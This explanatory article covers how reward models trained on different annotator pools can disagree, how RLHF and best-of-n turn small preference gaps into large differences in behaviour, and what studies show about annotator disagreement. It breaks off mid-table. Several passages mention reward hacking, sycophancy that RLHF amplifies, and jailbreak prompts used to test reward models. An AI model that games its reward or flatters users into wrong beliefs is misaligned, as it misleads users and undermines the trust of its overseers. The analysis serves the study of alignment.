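# Inconsistent values among reward models trained on separate groups of annotators

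## What is a reward model, and why would one system use several?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, so that the kind of answer people tend to choose gets a higher score. A separate language model, the policy, writes the answers that users read, and developers use the reward model's scores to train the policy. This whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and training the policy to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began.

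Reward models exist because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments usually come with a built-in reward. Most real tasks do not, so someone has to derive one from feedback. Once trained, a reward model can score far more answers than any team of people could read.

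Some developers use more than one reward model in the same system, and each model may be trained on the choices of a different group of people. This affects users only if four conditions hold: the groups want different things, the reward models learn the difference, the system treats the models as interchangeable, and the difference shows in its answers. No known study examines all four conditions together, so evidence about one doesn't show whether the others hold.

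### From one choice to a changed policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their plan to open a café is good. One candidate answer frankly lists three flaws. The other is warm and mentions the flaws in passing. This is a trade-off prompt because the answers serve different values, frankness and warmth, and neither answer is best on both. An annotator picks the frank one.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. At Meta, annotators wrote their own prompts, chose between two answers, and marked how much better the chosen one was (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Meta collected more than 1.4 million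 such comparisons. The prompts, answers and recorded choices make up a preference dataset, and the people who made the choices are its annotator pool.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model (the base model), remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in one that outputs a number. They then adjust the network until its numbers predict the annotators' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

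P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If the frank answer scores 2.0 and the warm one 1.0, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator picks the frank answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the frank answer and 1.31 if they chose the warm one, and the second case also changes the scores almost three times as much. If many annotators judged this pair and 73 in 100 chose the frank answer, the opposing changes would balance when the scores differed by about 1. In the ideal case, a reward model is therefore something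 like a poll of its annotators. In practice, each pair gets a handful of judgements at most, so the network also has to rely on judgements of similar pairs.

### Why raw scores from two models cannot be compared

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the predicted probability at 73%. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this in *Helping or Herding?* as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For any choice of C, the two reward models fit the training data equally well. Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling every score, for example, would raise it from 73% to 88%.

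A second reward model, trained on judgments from a different annotator pool, might score the frank answer 6.0 and the warm one 6.5. This model ranks the warm answer first, and the 0.5-point gap corresponds to a 62% probability that the warm answer is preferred. Both scores are higher than any the first model produced, but that is meaningless because only differences between scores from the same model matter.

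The constant causes trouble when a system combines scores. Under one cautious rule, each answer gets the lower of its two scores, so the frank answer gets 2.0, the warm one gets 1.0, and the frank answer wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores doesn't change the preferences it encodes, but the lower scores become −4.0 and −3.5, and the warm answer wins. A plain average would still rank the answers the same way, because the constant adds the same amount to both. Eisenstein and colleagues call minimums and medians meaningless when scores carry such a constant. To fix this, they add a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero, but a single shift does not remove an offset that varies by prompt.

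How much these offsets matter depends on how the scores are used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had each of six open reward models pick the top 30% of answers from a collection spanning 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but 23% to 50% of the selected answers changed. The new selections were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The offset that training leaves free therefore seems to hold some information about the prompt, but that is no reason to expect two models' offsets to match.

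### Two ways to use the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to produce answers that score well and that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy, which they measure by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The best possible policy under such a penalty has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

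π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The starting policy is π₀, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, so their formula has r divided by β. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so it cancels.

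The other use, best-of-n selection, involves no training. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires generating n times as much text per request. Eisenstein and colleagues note that best-of-n tends to beat reinforcement learning when the answers have to stay close to the starting policy.

For the café question, assume a starting policy that gives the frank and the warm answer equally often and never gives any other.

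| Chance that the user gets the frank answer | First reward model (2.0 against 1.0) | Second reward model (6.0 against 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 73% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 3 | 95% | 18% |
| Best-of-n, with one answer of each kind | 100% | 0% |

A modest difference between two pools of annotators can thus become a large difference in what a user reads. The percentages for reinforcement learning describe the theoretical optimum, but a real run may stop well short of it. Touvron and colleagues, for example, used penalties that correspond to a β of 100 or 200 but trained for only 200 to 400 rounds.

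The two methods also differ in when the reward model takes effect. Reinforcement learning builds the reward model's ranking into the policy during training, so changing the reward model afterwards has no effect until somebody retrains the policy. With best-of-n selection, changing the reward model can change the answer to the next request. But developers also use best-of-n during training. Touvron and colleagues, for example, had the policy write several answers, kept the top-scoring one, and trained the policy on it.

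### How a system comes to have several

The best-documented reason for using several reward models is to separate helpfulness from safety. Touvron and colleagues trained a model for each, reasoning that the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle with both. Annotators followed different guidelines for the two aims, but each model also trained on some of the comparisons collected for the other. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of pairs and the safety model on 56.2%. On the safety test set, the figures were 62.8% and 64.5%. The system used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

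The same split can occur without two groups of people. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 response pairs that another of its language models had judged. *LexReward* (2026) describes three reward models for Chinese legal answers. Each covers a different dimension of quality, and their training labels came from written rubrics.

Meta's chatbot is a closer example of reward models trained on separate annotator pools. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with three reward models. One learned from ordinary users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions, one from expert annotators' preferences, and one from experts' judgements of safety violations. The Love and safety scores were negatively correlated, partly because users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one. OpenAI has disclosed less, but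 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it says its reward signals come from "a variety of sources", and mentions that one ChatGPT update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Developers also buy comparisons from more than one supplier. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, combines general, science and coding judgements from Scale AI with multilingual ones from a second company, Translated. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. The team trained an English reward model and a multilingual one, and used each to train a separate policy. Scale AI's annotators gave strong verdicts more often than Translated's, who hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' training of annotators may explain this, but the prompts and languages also differed, so the cause cannot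 be identified from these data. Touvron and colleagues observed that the choice of vendor can markedly affect the resulting model, though they were discussing example answers written by annotators rather than choices between answers.

A system may also go through several versions of a reward model. As a policy improves, its answers stop resembling the ones its reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons every week and retrained its reward models as it produced five successive versions of the policy. Many researchers use an existing open reward model instead of training their own. *GD²PO* (2026), for example, uses helpfulness and safety reward models from another project.

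In the documented systems that use several reward models at once, the developers gave each model a specific job. Meta used a rule to determine when the safety model took over, and Han and colleagues paired each reward model with its own set of prompts. A looser arrangement is also plausible. A company could buy comparisons from suppliers in several countries, train a general-purpose reward model on each set, find that the models perform about equally well on the same test, and let any of them score the next request. Each part of this arrangement exists somewhere, but none of the developers above describes the combination.

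### Errors or values

Researchers call several reward models in one system an ensemble, but they use the word for two different things. Most of the literature is about ensembles whose members all learn from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size on identical comparisons, varying only the random seeds of the two training stages. Since the members share one target, any disagreement between them is error, and it makes sense to average their scores or mark down answers on which they disagree. When an ensemble of five picked the best of several summaries, its picks beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, against 85.3% for a typical single model. But the ensemble did not correct errors that all its members shared. Lists made up roughly 8% of answers in the preference data but about 50% of answers from policies trained for helpfulness, and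 the ensemble rewarded this shift just as its members did.

When reward models learn from different people's judgements, a disagreement between them may be an error, but it may also mean that one group prefers frankness and the other warmth. A rule that lowers the scores of disputed answers would then penalise the answers on which the groups' preferences differ. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated control tasks, where a method that filters out presumed labelling mistakes did less well as the number of annotators grew from 10 to 100, because much of the variation came from real differences in preference.

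Reward models trained on non-overlapping datasets were not necessarily trained on different groups of annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues split one collection of preferences and trained a reward model on each part, using one model to train the policy and the other to check it. A split like this can leave the same person's preferences in both parts. Annotators within a single group also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had all passed the same screening test, but they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

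Using the reward models in an ensemble interchangeably, so that any of them may do the scoring, is safe only if they would rank the candidate answers in the same order or differ in ways that favour no value over another. Equal accuracy does not establish this. Two reward models that each match the annotators on 70% of pairs could disagree with each other on anywhere from none to 60% of the pairs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models and concluded that they are not interchangeable. But some disagreement is to be expected even among models trained on the same annotators' judgements. Eisenstein and colleagues' models were almost equally accurate, yet two that differed in their first-stage seed picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the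 time.

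## Do different groups of annotators want different things?

Two preference datasets rarely share prompts or candidate answers, so a difference between them does not show that their annotators disagree. People who judge recipes and people who judge answers about explosives will produce different data even if they hold the same values. A cleaner test is to have every group judge the same answers. Studies that do this find real but mostly small differences between groups, and a lot of disagreement within each group. Whole datasets differ more, sometimes enough to reverse a preference, but the annotators are only one of several things that differ between them. This evidence bears on the first of the four conditions for an effect on users, that the groups want different things.

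### When everyone rates the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came at random from one pool of 1,761, so no group saw systematically different material. According to the paper's extended version (2025), a model with no safety filter wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Attention and speed checks removed about a quarter of the recruits.

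| Groups compared | Quality rated | First group's ratings, relative to the second's |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
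| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower |

Only these seven of the 20 combinations of trait and quality showed significant effects. Political views, for instance, made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity or helpfulness. The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. If so, the effects are smaller than they look. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving an answer one of the higher toxicity ratings, a similar man would have a 45% chance. The largest effect, 58%, would raise a 50% chance to 61%.

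A more basic problem is that these are differences in how high people rate answers, not in which answer they prefer. If conservatives gave every answer one extra point for emotional awareness, the point would cancel out of their comparisons, just as a constant added to all of a reward model's scores would.

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues tuned policies on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated the comparison on seven language models. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy straight from people's preferences without a reward model. Policies tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than policies tuned on conservatives'. The gap between policies tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. Policies tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points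 lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's.

The direction seems odd, because conservatives and Black participants had given the higher ratings for emotional awareness. The choice of judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, may partly explain it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it scored every policy's answers by a single idea of emotional awareness, so a policy that conservatives would find more considerate could still have scored lower. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of group changes a policy's score by a few points, but not that one group's policy is better. Because the experiment used no reward model, it also can't show how far two reward models would have differed.

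Agreement within each group was low. On Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. The average rating among women, for example, evidently combines the ratings of women who often disagree. Ali and colleagues also report that raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this figure is less informative than the alphas because an answer had only 3.1 raters on average and counted as disputed even if one chose 4 and the others 5.

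Experts and non-experts want much the same style of answer. In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 answer pairs, two experts, two non-experts and the language model GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had another language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as length or formality. They then computed a "strength" for each trait by taking the agreement beyond chance between these marks and the annotators' choices, and multiplying it by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. Strength runs from −1 to 1. For longer answers, it was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, it was between 0.10 and 0.13 for the human annotators and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. Even on the five traits where the annotators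 differed most, the strength had the same sign for every type of annotator.

Knowing which country an annotator lives in leaves much uncertainty about the values they prefer in a model's answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests, in their own language. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, people's scores centred roughly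 on the balanced answer, and a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

### Comparing whole datasets

Outside controlled experiments, however, developers usually work with datasets that differ in annotators, prompts, candidate answers and instructions all at once. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out what such datasets reward without deciding in advance what to look for.

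The method converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses the difference as a combination of 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, for example "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues keep the description only if it predicts the feature's presence in new pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices.

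Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. The sharpest conflict is over refusals. On LMArena (or Chatbot Arena), a public website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often toxic, and the winning answer often complied. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The annotators of PRISM, a demographically diverse dataset about contentious topics, penalised models for declining to give any opinion (14 points) but also for asserting a definite one (8 points).

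These features came from each dataset separately, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it was the largest disadvantage of all the features compared. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset described below, did not. Some preferences, notably those for direct answers and structured formatting, held in all five datasets.

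Such a list does not always show what the annotators value. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability itself. Reward models trained on two datasets can therefore differ on a value about which the annotators agree.

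The figures for length raise a similar doubt. Using the same measure as on MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found a strength of 0.16 for longer answers on LMArena, about half the strength for MultiPref's annotators. For concise answers, the figures were −0.09 on LMArena and between −0.26 and −0.32 on MultiPref. The gap between the datasets is larger than the gap between experts and non-experts within MultiPref. LMArena's users may care less about length, but strength also falls when fewer pairs differ on a trait, so the candidate answers may be responsible. On PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found preferences about length similar to those on LMArena, and a preference for more polite and less casual language. Movva and colleagues also found an aversion to informality on PRISM, though people may just expect a more serious tone in a conversation about abortion or religion.

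Two pools of annotators can also look more similar than they are, because the candidate answers limit which disagreements a dataset can record. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who is grieving. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model offers only secular answers, the two groups' choices will look alike. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, on average across models. Asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, which holds 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries.

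Several of these causes combine in sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who ought to be corrected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

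| | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall difference comes from ties. Without them, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. The difference in the last row is harder to attribute to ties. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, LMArena's voters clearly favoured answers that went along with it, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't.

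Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the role each dataset gives its annotators. LMArena's voters are real users choosing what they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the request, and Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. The same person might vote differently as a user than as a paid annotator. If so, part of the apparent difference between the groups comes from their roles.

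### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Annotators have to choose something even when they have no opinion. If most of their disagreement came from guesses and mistakes, there would be little point in asking whose values a dataset contains.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer to this objection in *Diverging Preferences*. They found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, leaving out cases with only slight preferences. They read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that taste or interpretation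 influenced more than 75% of the disputes.

The weak point is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers. People may disagree because one answer is longer, but the difference in length doesn't show that someone who chose the longer answer would choose it again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had judged the same thing more than once. One PRISM annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to content, such as greetings, that nobody could be expected to have a view on. Another 14 involved answers that people can reasonably see in two ways, such as a neutral reply about whether a celebrity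 is a good role model.

Those 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often people are inconsistent. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, because it had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of these prompts that made the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to its paraphrase. The ratings were therefore quite noisy, though most people were fairly consistent, and three pairs are too few to give reliable percentages.

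Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label of 11 prompts. The two sum to 28 prompts, or almost 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to add together the effects of two different filters.

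In this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues called annotators "inconsistent" if their ratings varied widely across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to their own ratings of random prompts. The term does not mean that they contradicted themselves on a repeated question. Someone who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others dangerous can be labeled inconsistent for good reasons. The more consistent half also rated the prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering replaced a mixed pool with a stricter one. The flipped labels are therefore at least as good evidence that the choice of annotators matters as that annotators are noisy.

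Some disagreement comes from annotators misapplying their instructions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three annotators and three language models labelled harmful conversations using written definitions. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators. The annotators tended to pick one category where several applied, and they flagged alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. Such mistakes may not cancel out within a pool of annotators, because everyone in it may have had the same training. Two suppliers could therefore deliver systematically different labels even if their annotators had identical values.

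Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and that both can be completely consistent. Repeating questions would therefore not expose this kind of problem.

Ali and colleagues argue instead that what looks like noise may carry information about safety. Tuning a policy on every individual rating lowered its toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 points when they reduced each answer's ratings to a majority vote. Minority ratings evidently contained something useful, which is a good reason to keep them. But averaging the ratings, the standard remedy for noise, lowered toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all, so the result doesn't show whether minority ratings reflect different values.

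### How much lies between pools, and how much within them

PluriHarms comes closest to a direct answer because every annotator rated every prompt. Li and colleagues recorded each annotator's demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of abuse online. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. These percentages are shares of all variation, including variation between prompts, so traits must explain a larger share of the disagreement about any single prompt, though probably still a minor one. Individuals also differed in Community Alignment. Its annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

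When different groups annotate the same material, most of the variation is within groups. Real annotator pools probably differ more than demographic groups do, because their suppliers, instructions and roles also vary. The comparisons of whole datasets found differences large enough to reverse a preference, but none of them shows how much of the difference comes from the annotators themselves.

Differences between pools can reverse a reward model's ranking even when they explain little of the variation in annotators' choices. Suppose two equally large pools judge the frank and the warm answer to the question about the café, and 60 in 100 annotators choose the frank one in the first pool and 40 in 100 in the second. Pool membership explains only 4% of the variance in these choices. (The total variance is 0.25, and the difference between pools contributes 0.01 because each pool's average lies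 0.1 from the overall average.) Yet the majorities are opposite, so reward models that correctly learned each pool's average would rank the two answers in opposite orders. If 90 in 100 chose the frank answer in one pool and 70 in 100 in the other, the pools would be just as far apart, but both would rank the frank answer first. Small differences between pools therefore matter most on trade-off prompts, where people are closely divided.

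## How does a group's preference become a reward model's value?

Training data record which answer an annotator chose, but usually not why, so whatever a reward model rewards is the closest thing it has to values. Theory and a few experiments indicate that reward models can learn the differences between annotator pools (the second of the four conditions), and that training a policy can greatly amplify small differences. But reward models also learn things that have little to do with anyone's values, such as which language model wrote an answer.

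### Two pools with opposite priorities

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reward model scores an answer by adding points for frankness and warmth. Annotators in pool A care more about frankness, so reward model A gives 2 points for frankness and 1 for warmth. Annotators in pool B care more about warmth, so reward model B gives 1 point for frankness and 2 for warmth.

| Pair of answers | Model A: score difference | Model A: chance of choosing the first | Model B: score difference | Model B: chance of choosing the first |
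|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank but cold, against warm but evasive | +1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Frank and warm, against neither | +3 | 95% | +3 | 95% |

Both groups of annotators like both qualities, so the two reward models agree whenever one answer has more of each. If 90% of the pairs in a test set are like that, and in the other 10% each answer has more of one quality, the models disagree on only 10% of the test set even though they disagree on every pair that involves a trade-off.

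An ordinary accuracy test would barely show this. If pool A labelled the test set according to the probabilities in the table, model A would match 93% of the choices and model B 88%. If the test set excluded the trade-offs, both would match 95%.

Real reward models don't come with a readable list of weights, but researchers can fit simpler models that do. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted such models to HH-RLHF and to SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The largest weight for HH-RLHF was on educational content, and clear structure also scored well. The largest weight for SHP was on conveying surprise. Because this comparison is between whole datasets, the difference can't be attributed to the annotators.

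Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They trained three reward models from the same base model on HH-RLHF, one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. Because the prompts in the original data reveal which criterion applies, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The labeling criterion clearly affects which answers a reward model favors. But these labels followed opposing instructions, partly carried out by a language model, and two groups of people would rarely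 differ so much.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

Two pools could also be much more alike. In another invented example, 55 in 100 annotators in the first pool prefer the frank answer about the café, and 45 in 100 in the second do. The score difference that reproduces the first pool's preference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about +0.20, and the second pool's is about −0.20. If β is 10, reinforcement learning multiplies these differences by ten. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the first trained policy gives the frank answer 88% of the time and the second 12%, so a 10-point gap between the annotator pools becomes a 76-point gap in the answers users read.

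Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general rule for two answers. The trained policy gives each answer in proportion to π₀ · p^β, where π₀ is how often the starting policy gives it and p is the share of annotators who prefer it. (Their β, like Rafailov and colleagues', is the inverse of this one.) Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use penalties that correspond to a β between 10 and 100. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and annotators split 80/20, the trained policy would match that split with a β of 1, but would give the minority's answer only about once in a million times with a β of 10. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a policy trained with no penalty would give only the majority's answer.

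These are theoretical optima, and a real policy chooses among many answers, not two. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a given behaviour more common:

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over those answers, m₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the average over all answers.

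Because of the factor p(1 − p), the annotators' split has the most effect when the starting policy gives each answer about half the time, and little effect when it nearly always gives the same answer. If the starting policy gave the frank answer 99.9% of the time, both trained policies in the example would still give it more than 99% of the time.

The exponential, however, gives a few very high-scoring answers a lot of influence. Suppose every warm answer scores 0.2, while 90% of frank answers score 0 and the other 10% score 1. Warm answers score higher on average, and with a β of 1, a policy that began by giving frank answers half the time now gives them 49% of the time. With a β of 10, it gives them 99.7% of the time, because the highest-scoring frank answers receive nearly all the probability. Two reward models can therefore agree on which kind of answer is better on average and still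 produce opposite policies.

Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy. If annotators favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model may learn to favour agreement, and training then makes the policy more agreeable. Such score gaps were common in their experiments, and the direction of the gap predicted which way the policy's behaviour drifted. By this reasoning, a reward model trained on LMArena's votes, which favoured agreeing with users' wrong moral claims, should make a policy more sycophantic about such claims, while one trained on Community Alignment should not. This prediction assumes that the policy's own answers resemble the ones the annotators compared.

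The starting figure of 0.20 may be too low for many real reward models. Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 55 to 45 split is treated as 100 to 0. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict ratings on a five-point scale from HelpSteer2. When each pair's labels were merged into one, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training a policy on such scores would push it toward the higher-scoring answer almost as hard when annotators disagree as when they agree.

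Amplification enlarges chance differences between samples of annotators as well as real differences in their values. If a pool is evenly split and 100 of its members judge a pair, the result will be 55 to 45 or more lopsided over a third of the time. Two samples from the same pool could therefore produce the 88% and 12% policies, so a large difference in behaviour does not show that the annotators had different values.

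### How one score settles a disagreement

Annotators within a pool also disagree with each other, but the reward model gives each answer only one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and their mood. They prove that when hidden context causes disagreement, standard training combines annotators' conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

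This is not majority rule, as a case from their proof shows. Applied to the café question, with a vague answer added, it looks like this:

| Share of annotators | Value they place on the frank answer | On the warm answer | On the vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

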